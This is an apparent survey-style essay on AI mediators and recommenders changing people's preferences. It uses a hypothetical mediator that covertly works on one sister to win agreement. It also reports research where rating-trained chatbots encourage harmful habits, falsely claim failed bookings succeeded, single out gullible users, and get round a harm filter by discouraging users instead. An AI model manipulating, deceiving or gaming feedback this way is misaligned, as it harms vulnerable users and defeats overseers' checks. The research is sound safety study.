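List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, describes a widely held view that democracy needs both voting and reasoned, well-informed discussion under conditions of equality and respect. One hope was that such discussion would lead everyone to want the same thing. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, call this hope naive and test the more modest idea that discussion brings preferences closer to being *single-peaked*.

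A group's preferences are single-peaked if the options can be lined up so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. Suppose a town must choose between coal, natural gas and wind power. If everyone sees this as a choice between cheap and clean energy, coal goes at one end, wind at the other and gas in the middle. People can still disagree about which is best, but nobody ranks gas last.

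Without a shared ordering, majority preferences can form a cycle. If a third of the town ranks coal above gas above wind, a third ranks gas above wind above coal, and a third ranks wind above coal above gas, majorities prefer coal to gas, gas to wind, and wind to coal. This can't happen when preferences are single-peaked. In a group with an odd number of people, the median person's favourite then beats every other option in a majority vote, which makes it a natural compromise.

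List and colleagues used data from nine Deliberative Polls. In each, a random sample of the public answered a questionnaire, spent a weekend discussing the issue and questioning experts, and then answered it again. For each of 13 issues, the researchers found the ordering of the options that fitted the most people and recorded the share it fitted. On average, that share was 0.101 higher after the weekend. It rose by 0.141 on issues that had received little public attention, such as electricity policy in Texas, and barely changed on prominent ones, such as the future of the British monarchy. The rise was 0.147 among participants who ended up knowing more and 0.052 among the rest, which suggests people were doing more than copying politicians they trusted.

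Agreement about the best option rose on four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. The weekends did change people's preferences, though. On eight issues, the option that could beat every other in a majority vote was different afterwards. A mediator rewarded for getting people to share a first choice would, on average, have lost reward by running these weekends, even though participants learned a great deal and came closer to agreeing about what divided them.

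Some of these changes may have been in beliefs rather than wants. But three of the Texas polls also asked people to rank broad goals, such as low cost and environmental quality, which are closer to wants. The share rose by 0.116 in those rankings.

A shared ordering helps less in a conflict between two people. A and B, who share the thermostat, already have single-peaked preferences, since each likes a temperature less the further it is from their ideal, but they still want different temperatures. In larger groups, a shared ordering can also leave somebody out. If residents order the energy options from cheapest to cleanest, that ordering doesn't capture the view of someone who opposes a wind farm because it would stand on a burial ground.

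### Learning to want less

The standard example of a suspect change is the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, though he would have been better off with them. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) calls a desire that has adjusted to what is available an *adaptive preference*. He asks why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants if those wants come from a process that pre-empts the choice. If wants adapted completely, any policy would satisfy them, so their satisfaction would be no guide to which policy to choose.

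Elster contrasts the fox with people who plan their own character, such as a Buddhist who sets out to want less. The fox's desires changed "behind his back", without his deciding to change them. Elster also treats desires that another person deliberately induces as a separate category, so a mediator that persuades someone to want something else isn't producing sour grapes in his sense. The mediator could still cause sour grapes by making an option look out of reach.

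The economist Amartya Sen was more concerned with people who had never wanted much. Nussbaum recounts his example of a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 45.6 per cent of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only 2.5 per cent of widows did, although widows tended to be especially deprived of health care and food. The survey recorded what people said about their health, not what they wanted, but a government that sent doctors wherever people complained would have sent them mostly to the men.

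One of Nussbaum's examples is Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. She didn't protest, because she thought this was how things were and would remain. A mediator that surveyed the kiln's workers might have found no dispute to settle. In *The Subjection of Women*, John Stuart Mill wrote that men had used education to cultivate this kind of acceptance in women, because they wanted "not a forced slave but a willing one". If Mill was right, the stronger party had resolved a goal conflict by changing what the weaker party wanted.

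Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators dismiss adaptive preferences entirely. Everyone gives up impossible wishes, usually to their benefit. Nussbaum points out that children stop wanting to fly like birds, and that she gave up wanting to be the best opera singer in the world. Some philosophers go further and hold that an adaptive preference can be fully rational if the person approves of it on reflection. A footballer who loses the use of his legs may come to love chess, and it would be insulting to tell him that this love doesn't count.

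Nussbaum replies that only a theory of justice can separate her own case from Jayamma's. People have a right to fair treatment at work, but nobody has a right to be a great singer. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, looks instead at how the preference arose. He argues that adaptation undermines autonomy because the influence is covert, meaning that the person can't be aware of the real explanation for what she wants. On this view, the fox's change of heart would undermine autonomy, but knowingly giving up an ambition would not. A person's approval of her preference on reflection doesn't answer either objection if the same upbringing shaped both the preference and the standards she judges it by.

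Outsiders can also see adaptation where there is none. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns cites Serene Khader's warning that observers may mistake a lack of options for a state of mind, or a deliberate trade-off for low ambition. Evidence is mixed on how common adaptation is. A study of British people born in 1970 found that their aspirations reflected their social background, while a reviewer in development studies found only limited support for the adaptation argument.

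### Why this person and not the other?

The thermostat system changed A's preference rather than B's only because A's was easier to change. It would have done the same if A had needed a cool room for medical reasons and B had merely liked wearing T-shirts indoors.

Someone may be easy to persuade for a relevant reason, such as caring less about the outcome, but also because of loneliness, poverty or a lifetime of giving way. Sen wrote that people in terrible circumstances can learn to have "realistic" desires and to take pleasure in small mercies. Such people are easy to satisfy and probably also easy to persuade. If so, a system that minimises effort will ask them to change the most, even though they have already given up the most.

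Scoring outcomes by people's original preferences doesn't solve this, because people may have become resigned before the system had any influence. Suppose A has learned to put up with discomfort and reports only half of it. A system that minimises total reported discomfort, without influencing anybody, then sets the room to 23 degrees instead of 22. Nussbaum notes that the reverse can happen to privileged people, who get used to others looking after them and feel unusually discontented when it stops. A system that relied on reported discomfort would give them extra weight.

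### The sisters' house

Suppose two sisters, Nora and Ella, inherit their mother's house. Nora wants to sell it. Ella, who nursed their mother there and has little money, wants to keep living in it. They could compromise by renting out the house for three years and then deciding. Instead, their AI mediator, trained to maximise the share of disputes that end in agreement, spends six weeks talking to Ella late at night about fresh starts. It leaves Nora alone because she is busy and stubborn. By the seventh week Ella wants to sell, and both sisters say they are happy.

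Whether this was manipulation depends on the definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) identifies four elements that a definition might include: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The mediator had an incentive, since changing someone's mind raised its score in training. Its intent is less clear. A system has intent in the paper's sense if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect an objective, whether or not it has a mind. But the mediator may only have learned that talk of fresh starts often leads to signatures.

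The influence was covert because Ella didn't know how the mediator was trying to change her. To establish harm, an observer would have to compare her life now with the life she would have had in the house, and decide which version of Ella should judge. Carroll and colleagues see problems with including each element in a definition of manipulation and with leaving it out. For instance, a definition without intent would count a system's accidental influence as manipulation, but there is no agreed way to measure intent.

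Changing the details of the story shows how proposed criteria for legitimate influence apply. Suppose first that the mediator had given Ella reasons she could assess. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts rhetoric, which aims to convince an audience for a given purpose, with philosophical discussion in the Socratic tradition. It presents philosophy as the only general model for changing people's views while preserving their autonomy. In such a discussion, Ella might work out, checking each step herself, that what she really wants is to feel close to her mother, and that living alone in the house would be a poor way to do it.

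Ella would have much less to check if the mediator just told her that keeping the house was selfish. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, says users' value judgements are distorted when they uncritically adopt an assistant's confident moral verdicts. But people can also manipulate others with sound reasons. Carroll and colleagues point out that a person who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about recent crashes that really happened. If the mediator gave Ella every true argument for selling and none for staying, she would have plenty to assess, but the mediator would still have chosen the conclusion they supported.

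Suppose the mediator tells Ella that it wants her to sell because an agreement will raise its score. Carroll and colleagues argue that when people know about an influence, it is persuasion if they meaningfully assent to it and coercion if they don't. Ella may fit neither description. If the mediator keeps pressing her after she has asked it to stop, she is aware of the influence and doesn't assent to it. But a definition they cite says coercion means limiting someone to a single acceptable choice, and Ella can always close her laptop. Ashton and Franklin's view fits her case better. They hold that people can be manipulated even when they know about the influence and understand how it works. The mediator's openness gives Ella a chance to resist, but she may be too tired to use it.

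Consent beforehand helps more. If Ella had asked the mediator to help her let go of the house, its nightly conversations with her would look like a service to her. Consent can even make up for secrecy about the method. Colburn allows that someone who has failed to change her own character might ask an expert to influence her covertly. But Ella's consent would mean little if Nora's lawyer had threatened to force a sale, or if the mediator had already spent a week wearing her down.

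### Being glad afterwards

Ella says she is happy with the result, and many people would say that settles the matter. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for *nudges*, which steer people's choices without removing options. They judge a nudge by whether it leaves people better off in their own eyes.

Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, shows how the test fails when a nudge changes the values people use to judge it. He imagines that he prefers to remain child-free but knows he would come to prefer being a parent if he adopted a child. If the government nudged him into adopting, he would be glad afterwards, so the nudge would pass the test. But the government would have been promoting a goal he didn't have at the time and acquired only because of the nudge.

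Asking people for their approval both before and after a change doesn't fully solve the problem. *Nudging for Changing Selves*, a Cardiff University blog post, describes a person who values both parenthood and a child-free life highly but slightly prefers parenthood, rating them, say, 10 and 9. After a nudge leads them to become a parent, those ratings fall to 3 and 2. They approve of the nudge at both times, but they now rate their life at 3, when they would have gone on rating a child-free life at 9.

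Ella's gladness is weak evidence because she would probably have been glad whether or not the change was good for her. Suppose 95 per cent of the people whom the mediator changes for the better say they are glad, and so do 90 per cent of those it changes for the worse. If an observer initially thinks the two equally likely, hearing that Ella is glad raises the probability that the change was good from 50 per cent to about 51. Regret would be much stronger evidence, lowering the probability to 33 per cent.

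People may also approve of an option partly because they chose it. *Constructive Alignment* cites research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it and value the rejected one less, especially when their original preferences were weak or uncertain.

Ella's gladness also doesn't show that she was the right sister to change. Nora might now be just as glad if the mediator had talked her into keeping the house. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) accepts that people may be content with the results of two or more nudges. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that the "as judged by themselves" test has no unique answer for some life-changing decisions.

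A person's endorsement of a changed preference counts for more when they could easily have rejected it. The women in Andhra Pradesh had lived both with and without the changes the programme brought, and they wouldn't have chosen to go back. Nussbaum gives weight to that, but she also argues separately that health and nutrition are good for people whatever they have learned to expect.

An observer could offer Ella the house again six months after the mediator stopped talking to her. According to Nussbaum, Elster thinks that preferences that have adapted to circumstances can easily change back, while changes based on learning are likely to last. If Ella took the house, she had probably just given up hope of keeping it. If she refused, she might have learned something, or the mediator might have been skilled enough to change her preference lastingly without teaching her anything.

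*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) focuses on whether people have meaningful options, can refuse or leave, and can still revise their aims. On that view, the three-year let has an advantage over the sale, because Ella could still change her mind.

### Treating the parties alike

Even if Ella had had good reasons, known the mediator's aim, consented in advance and been glad afterwards, the mediator would still have tried to change only her. A fair process needs some symmetry between the parties, but they don't have to change by the same amount. If Ella thought the house was sound when it was actually about to collapse, it would be fair for only her to change.

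Requiring equal movement doesn't remove the incentive to influence people either. If the thermostat system has to lower B's ideal by as much as it raises A's, its best plan is to move each ideal by 1.25 degrees. The room stays at 22, so neither person gains at the other's expense. But the system's total still falls from 18 to about 14.9, and it has changed the preferences of two people who could have compromised instead.

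A better requirement is that the mediator should be equally willing to question either party's wishes, regardless of who is easier to persuade. An auditor could check this with simulated sisters. In one run, Nora has the sleepless nights and Ella the busy job, but each sister keeps her own reasons. If the mediator switches from Ella to Nora as the one whose wishes it tries to change, it was choosing the easier target. In another run, the sisters swap reasons but keep their temperaments. If the mediator still tries to change Ella's wishes, the sisters' reasons made no difference to its choice.

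Discussions between people can be lopsided too. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, examines claims that group discussion makes attitudes more alike, pushes them towards an extreme or lets some participants dominate. Moderators at Deliberative Polls try to prevent domination by making sure everyone takes part, and they don't steer people towards or away from consensus. Ella's mediator could have given both sisters equal time and still had a reason to steer them towards consensus, as long as its score depended on agreement.

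## Training experiments and simulations

A system may never learn to change people, even when its objective rewards doing so. In their survey of manipulation by AI systems, Carroll and colleagues give reasons such as limited data, too little training, and training that settles on a decent strategy before finding the best one. Researchers have therefore trained systems on measures of satisfaction, without instructing them to change anybody, and looked at what the systems learned. Almost all of these experiments use simulated people, because repeatedly training a manipulative system on real people would be expensive and ethically doubtful, and nobody can read a real person's preferences directly.

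### Recommenders that changed their users

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a toy news recommender and scored it by how accurately it predicted which article a user would click. The recommender could improve its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. Whenever it put an article at the top of the page, the type of user who saw it became more interested in the topic. Users who liked the top articles also came back more often, while the others came back less often.

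Krueger and his co-authors compared two ways of training the same simulated recommender. The first adjusted it after each prediction without considering later ones. The second added *population-based training*, which ran 20 recommenders side by side and, every ten steps, replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. Over 20 runs, the copying raised accuracy sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. The extra change appeared only once accuracy passed 60 per cent. The researchers had programmed users to change under either method, and were testing whether the training method increased that change.

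The objective was identical in both cases, so a designer who checked only the objective would have missed the difference. In a simpler test in the same paper, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more now, while cooperating adds a full point to the next round. An agent trained to count only the current reward should always defect. With ordinary training it did, but with population-based training it often cooperated. Even without any copying, agents trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. A system meant to be short-sighted may therefore still learn to give up current reward for later reward.

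Krueger and colleagues proposed moving each learner between copies of its environment, so that any influence it had would benefit a different learner. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) used Q-learning rather than population-based training, which they argued was unlike the methods platforms were adopting. Their recommender showed each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and was rewarded for clicks. The five simulated users ranged from strong left to strong right. A strong-left user clicked on left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and on others with probability 0.1. Showing a partisan user articles from the opposing side made them more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a probability of 0.75.

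Showing this user a right-wing article therefore lost 0.3 of an expected click, but if enough of them pushed the user to the limit, every later left-wing article gained 0.35. The recommender learned to exploit this by spending roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's side, the second quarter showing mostly the opposing side, and the second half showing the user's own side. It used the same strategy on right-wing users, and much the same one on four users who were not in its training. It mostly gave the centrist centrist articles, because it had no way to increase that user's expected clicks.

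A simple, less manipulative strategy, which chose sources at random for ten articles and then kept to whichever had done best, achieved a slightly lower total. Yet when Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the recommender, it kept returning to the polarising strategy, even though its advantage was small.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied how recommenders shift users' preferences and tested a penalty on those shifts. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle, with most users starting near 130 degrees. Users drifted towards tastes that they expected the recommender to serve well. Users with tastes in some parts of the circle also chose less randomly, so a recommender that moved users there got more engagement.

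The researchers scored each recommender by users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if shown random items. Ashton and Franklin criticised this last measure as a stand-in for natural change. The researchers trained the penalised versions on all three scores, weighted equally, and the others on only the first.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random items |
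|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender scored best by the preferences people ended up with and worst by the ones they started with, as the thermostat system did when it changed A. The penalty reversed this. It also cut engagement by 30 per cent, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight but that left the penalised system below even the short-sighted one. The penalised system trained on the measures in the other two columns, so its improvement there is less surprising than it looks.

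More usefully, the penalty worked without access to the true rule by which users changed. The researchers trained a model of users on 7,500 records of what people had been shown and what they chose, then trained the recommender on that model. With the original simulated users, this recommender had a combined score of 15.52, against 16.05 for one trained on those users directly. The model made the unpenalised long-horizon recommender look safer than it was, estimating its initial-preference score at 1.28 instead of −0.08, but still ranked the recommenders correctly. The method also assumes that designers know how people choose, given their preferences. The researchers acknowledge that they picked a setup in which a long-horizon recommender would manipulate people.

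### Chatbots trained on user ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this question in language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained chatbot from Meta. In most of the experiments, the same model also played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10 from that user's point of view. After each round of conversations, the researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth as a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down. They trained the chatbot to make replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

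In one setting, users described a harmful habit to a therapy chatbot and gave high ratings to replies that encouraged it. One user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, wanted to hear that she could take medicine from work, sell it, and replace it after a win. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. In another setting, users asked political questions, and the chatbot learned to agree with them no matter how extreme their views were.

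In a third experiment, users asked the chatbot to book things such as flights, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the trip was a good idea given the weather.

The last setting involved people undecided about something risky, such as smoking or gambling for the first time. In the simulation, those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more people went ahead.

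These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, even though they could arise only through random variation in the chatbot's replies. They also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. The experiments provide little evidence for or against the prediction that longer interactions favour influence. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps.

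Most of this was not preference change. The pharmacist already wanted encouragement, and the traveller with the imaginary ticket had acquired a false belief. Williams and his co-authors call the behaviour *feedback gaming* and say that "tampering" would better suit deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in preferences or values. The traveller whom the chatbot discouraged from booking is the closest case to preference change, because the chatbot couldn't supply what the traveller wanted and tried to make them stop wanting it. But the researchers classified the chatbot's messages and did not check what the traveller wanted afterwards. They recorded whether the undecided users took the risk, which users might do without any change in what they want.

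### How few susceptible users it took

Not everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging an addiction, so Williams and his co-authors divided the therapy chatbot's users into *gameable* ones, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and others, who didn't. The chatbot saw notes describing each gameable user as gullible or overdependent and each of the others as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, it learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the others appropriate advice.

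A short calculation shows why so small a minority can matter. Suppose a harmful reply raises the rating by $g$ with a gameable user and lowers it by $l$ with anyone else, and that a share $q$ of users are gameable. If the chatbot can't tell them apart, harmful replies raise its average rating only when

$$qg>(1-q)\,l$$

If 2 per cent of users are gameable and the chatbot cannot tell them from the others, gaming raises its average rating only if the gain from each gameable user is more than 49 times the loss from each other user. If the chatbot can tell them apart perfectly, any gain is enough, however few gameable users there are. Personalisation therefore removes the protection that the majority's ratings would otherwise give gameable users.

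The chatbot also learned to target gameable users when its notes didn't call them "gullible". In follow-up tests with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the notes sometimes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned harmful behaviour faster from this cue than from the original descriptions, perhaps because describing someone as gullible had prompted it to be careful. When both groups began with identical messages and the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users. It also did so in 20 per cent of conversations with the others, mistaking them for gameable users.

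This partly supports the prediction that pressure falls on whoever is easiest to influence. Through ordinary training, the chatbot learned to identify susceptible users and treat them differently, without being told to. But these users were not in conflict with one another. Each rated their own conversation, and the chatbot never had to decide which of two people to change so that both could be satisfied. An audit like the one with the simulated sisters would test that choice.

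*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) sets up a cleaner comparison for customer-service assistants. An operator instructs the assistant to steer customers towards a particular option, sometimes in secret. One customer says money is extremely tight, and an otherwise identical customer says money is no issue. Other pairs differ in how anxious the customers are, how well they understand the product, or whether they have somebody to talk to, and the test uses a dozen rewordings of each statement. Because only that statement changes, a difference in how often the assistant pushes the option would be hard to attribute to anything else. However, the goal comes from the operator's instructions, so the test can show whether the assistant targets certain customers but not whether training on satisfaction causes it to do so.

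### Safeguards that backfired

Williams and his co-authors first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. These examples made up to three quarters of the data but did little to reduce the harmful advice in the therapy setting. They did improve the chatbot's results on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter people and agree with them), so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the safeguard had worked.

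The tests missed much of the problem. Training on gameable users often made no difference to the scores, and it made none in the 2 per cent case. We would expect this if the chatbot behaves badly only in response to learned cues that a person is susceptible, since a general test is unlikely to include those cues.

The second safeguard used another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a set of written principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that counted the removed conversations as thumbs down. These often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that got through.

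The result in the booking setting is the most relevant to preference change. The filter stopped the chatbot from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, so the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter could see the failed tool call, and its instructions even gave hiding an error as an example of deception. With lies blocked, discouragement was the best remaining way to avoid a bad rating. A traveller would eventually discover that a ticket didn't exist, but might never realise that the chatbot had raised doubts about the weather to hide a broken booking tool.

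The researchers also had a trained therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes while planning to deceive them for their own good. Monitoring for openly selfish reasoning would have missed most of these cases. The researchers are cautious about treating the chatbot's stated reasons as the real cause of its behaviour, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

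### Later training on simulated approval

Researchers have continued to train language models on simulated reactions. El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) studies misalignment that emerges when models compete for audiences. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a system on simulated engagement. It acknowledges that others could use such rewards to promote addictive behaviour, and says its framework focuses on long-term satisfaction for that reason. But as the polarising recommender showed, a long-term objective doesn't remove the incentive to influence people.

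In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers repeatedly update a chatbot on feedback from much kinder simulated users, who praise its clarity or usefulness, accept refusals without complaint and never ask for anything harmful. They argue that even benign training on a model's own outputs can make it misaligned. If so, a chatbot that behaves worse after training on user feedback has not necessarily learned to exploit anyone. Williams and his co-authors have good evidence against this explanation for their own chatbot, because it behaved badly with gameable users and appropriately with the others, whereas general deterioration would have affected both groups.

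### Training models to agree

The chatbots described so far served one person at a time. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a model on disputes between two parties. They gave two copies of Qwen3-14B, an open model, opposing personas, such as one focused on minimising costs and one on maximising quality. The copies then discussed one of 1,100 invented dilemmas for up to seven rounds. Only one copy learned during the discussion.

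A separate model decided whether the two parties had agreed on a concrete plan. If they had, it scored the outcome from 0 to 5 for "collective agency", a measure that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Failing to agree scored zero, the same as the worst possible agreement.

The training method compares eight attempts at the same dilemma. If seven reach agreements worth 4 points and one fails, the average is 3.5, and the failed attempt is about 2.6 standard deviations below it. Training then strongly discourages whatever the model said in that attempt, even if it was right to hold out.

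Agreement on new dilemmas rose from about 91 to 97 per cent during training, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. A judge model also chose the trained model's resolutions over the original's in 57 to 63 per cent of the comparisons that gave a consistent verdict. Each persona was a fixed instruction, so these results don't measure a change in what the parties want. The extra agreements must have come from better proposals, easier concessions or something else that left the personas unchanged. Anantaprayoon and colleagues warn that faster agreement may reflect premature compromise, and suggest measuring how well the final plan satisfies each party's objective.

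One of their examples does involve changing somebody's mind, though not either negotiator's. A therapist's client has confessed to a crime for which another person is in prison. One persona wants to protect the client's confidentiality and the other wants justice for the prisoner. The trained model proposed guiding the client to come forward voluntarily, presenting this as moral restitution. That would satisfy both personas, but only if the client, who took no part in the discussion, became willing to do it. It may well be the best answer available, and the untrained model also relied on the client coming forward, so the training didn't create the idea. Still, the scoring didn't separately check how anyone would persuade the client.

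Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, ran more than 14,000 simulated mediations based on 330 civil disputes from a database published by China's Supreme People's Court. Language models played the mediator and the parties. The researchers did not train the mediator, but in some runs they told every party to follow a particular style. A mediation succeeded if every party accepted the final proposal, and a model rated the parties' satisfaction from 0 to 100.

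| Style of all parties | Success rate | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| None assigned | 82% | 54.8 |
| Competing | 11% | 35.0 |
| Accommodating | 97% | 53.4 |
| Collaborating | 99% | 61.1 |

Accommodating parties put the other side's interests ahead of their own. They accepted proposals far more often than parties with no assigned style but were no more satisfied. Chen and colleagues call this surface-level consensus, in which people agree outwardly but remain dissatisfied. If a mediator rewarded for acceptances could make everyone accommodating, its score would rise by 15 percentage points, nearly to the level it would reach by helping them collaborate.

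The satisfaction scores separate accommodating from collaborating parties, but they are rough. The judge model's agreement with the majority view of three legal experts was 0.36 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The experts agreed with one another about as poorly, at 0.34. The gap between accommodating and collaborating parties is therefore more informative than the 1.4-point gap between accommodating parties and those with no assigned style.

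These scores don't measure preference change either, and the researchers assigned the styles, so the mediator didn't produce them. Researchers could easily question the parties privately before and after a simulated mediation, but the answers would be hard to interpret, since a model playing a party may repeat the wishes in its instructions or go along with the last thing the mediator said.

### The designer decides how people change

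In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender showed partisans content from the opposing side because this made them more partisan. If it had made them more moderate, the same algorithm would have lost clicks by showing it. Simulations like this can establish that ordinary training finds and exploits a weakness the designer built into the simulated users, but not how many real people have that weakness or how much effort it would take to exploit.

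Williams and his co-authors reply that their result needs only a small minority of users to give gameable feedback, which is plausible. That is a good defence for a chatbot that serves millions of people separately, but it helps less with a dispute, where the outcome depends on whether changing one particular party's preferences would cost less than a compromise. Like the models of minimum cost consensus, the experiments assume that cost instead of measuring it.

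Using a language model to play the user avoids a handwritten rule but introduces other distortions. *PRISM-X* (2026) compares real and simulated users in conversation with chatbots. The chatbots were more sycophantic than the real users they talked to, but less sycophantic than the simulated ones. Simulated users became highly agreeable as soon as they had something to agree with and grew more so, while real people's agreeableness rose only gently. Simulated users also kept seeking a personal relationship at a steady rate however the chatbot replied. Their excessive agreeableness would probably make persuasion look too easy, and their unvarying relationship-seeking could hide real effects on people.

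Better training data may reduce the problem. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains user simulators on real conversations, but notes that conversation logs generally don't record why users say what they say. It therefore adds data in which people reported their reasons for each message and their reactions to each reply. If accurate, these reports could help distinguish a user who has come to want something else from one who has given up.

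Williams and his co-authors cite some evidence from real people, a user study by Wen and colleagues published at about the same time. In that study, training on human feedback led language models to mislead the people evaluating them on factual and coding questions. However, the models changed the evaluators' beliefs about whether an answer was correct rather than their preferences, and the evaluators had no dispute with anyone.

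## Experiments with AI mediators and human groups

Researchers have also tested AI mediators on real people, whose wishes were not scripted. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that agreement would emerge if rational people deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

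### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

Participants work in groups of about five but never talk to one another. Each spends five minutes privately writing a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The machine turns these paragraphs into a group statement that it predicts everyone will endorse.

The machine combines two versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. The larger one, trained on statements that earlier participants rated highly, drafts 16 candidate statements. The smaller one, trained on earlier participants' real rankings, reads what each participant wrote and predicts how that person would rank the 16. The machine then holds a simulated election, combining the predicted rankings with equal weight for each person under a voting rule that prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote.

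The participants then rank the winners of several such elections themselves. Each writes a private critique of the top statement, and the machine uses the critiques to draft revised versions. When participants chose between the best original statement and the best revision, they preferred the revision 64 to 68 per cent of the time. In a further test, participants also ranked revisions based on their critiques above ones drafted without them, so they didn't prefer the revision just because it came later.

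The researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups. Each group's human mediator was a sixth participant who received some training, wrote a statement and earned a bonus if the others preferred it. The others preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time.

### What happened to people's views

People can endorse a statement without changing their minds, so Tessler and colleagues also measured opinions directly. Participants rated their own position on each question before the session's first discussion and again after its last. For each group, the researchers subtracted the percentage on the smaller side of an issue from the percentage on the larger side. A group of five scores 60 if it splits four to one and 20 if it splits three to two.

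This score rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in three separate cohorts, an average of about 8. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such move in every five discussions. The share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent in the first cohort, and by similar amounts in the other two.

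Reading other people's opinions didn't have this effect. A further 372 people rated one another's paragraphs instead of group statements, and their agreement score fell by half a point, indistinguishable from no change. This cohort is only a rough no-action baseline, because the researchers recruited it separately instead of randomly assigning participants to conditions. The readers also wrote no critiques, and writing a critique might lead someone to reconsider. But the groups with human mediators wrote no critiques either, and an exploratory analysis found that they also converged when they preferred the human's statement. This suggests the change came from receiving a statement the group liked, whether a person or the AI wrote it.

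People moved towards majorities more often than towards minorities. Of the 1,047 discussions in the three cohorts, 803 began with some disagreement. The majority side grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions, depending on the cohort, and the minority side in 20 to 26 per cent.

The revised statements gave more weight to minority opinions than the first ones did, even though people were shifting towards the majority. The researchers used software that represents text as numbers to place every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", then estimated how much weight each statement gave to minority opinions. Minorities made up 29 per cent of these groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. An auditor who read only the statements would conclude that the minority had gained ground.

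Tessler and colleagues checked whether a slant in the machine's writing had caused the shift. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements didn't move further towards the majority. This is reassuring about the most obvious kind of bias, but the test compares groups with one another, so it would miss a slant that affected them all equally. It also measures only the position a statement takes, and two statements that take the same position can differ in how persuasive they are.

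The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. All the groups discussed the same nine questions. In an exploratory analysis, opinion shifted in a consistent direction across groups on five of the questions.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
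| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
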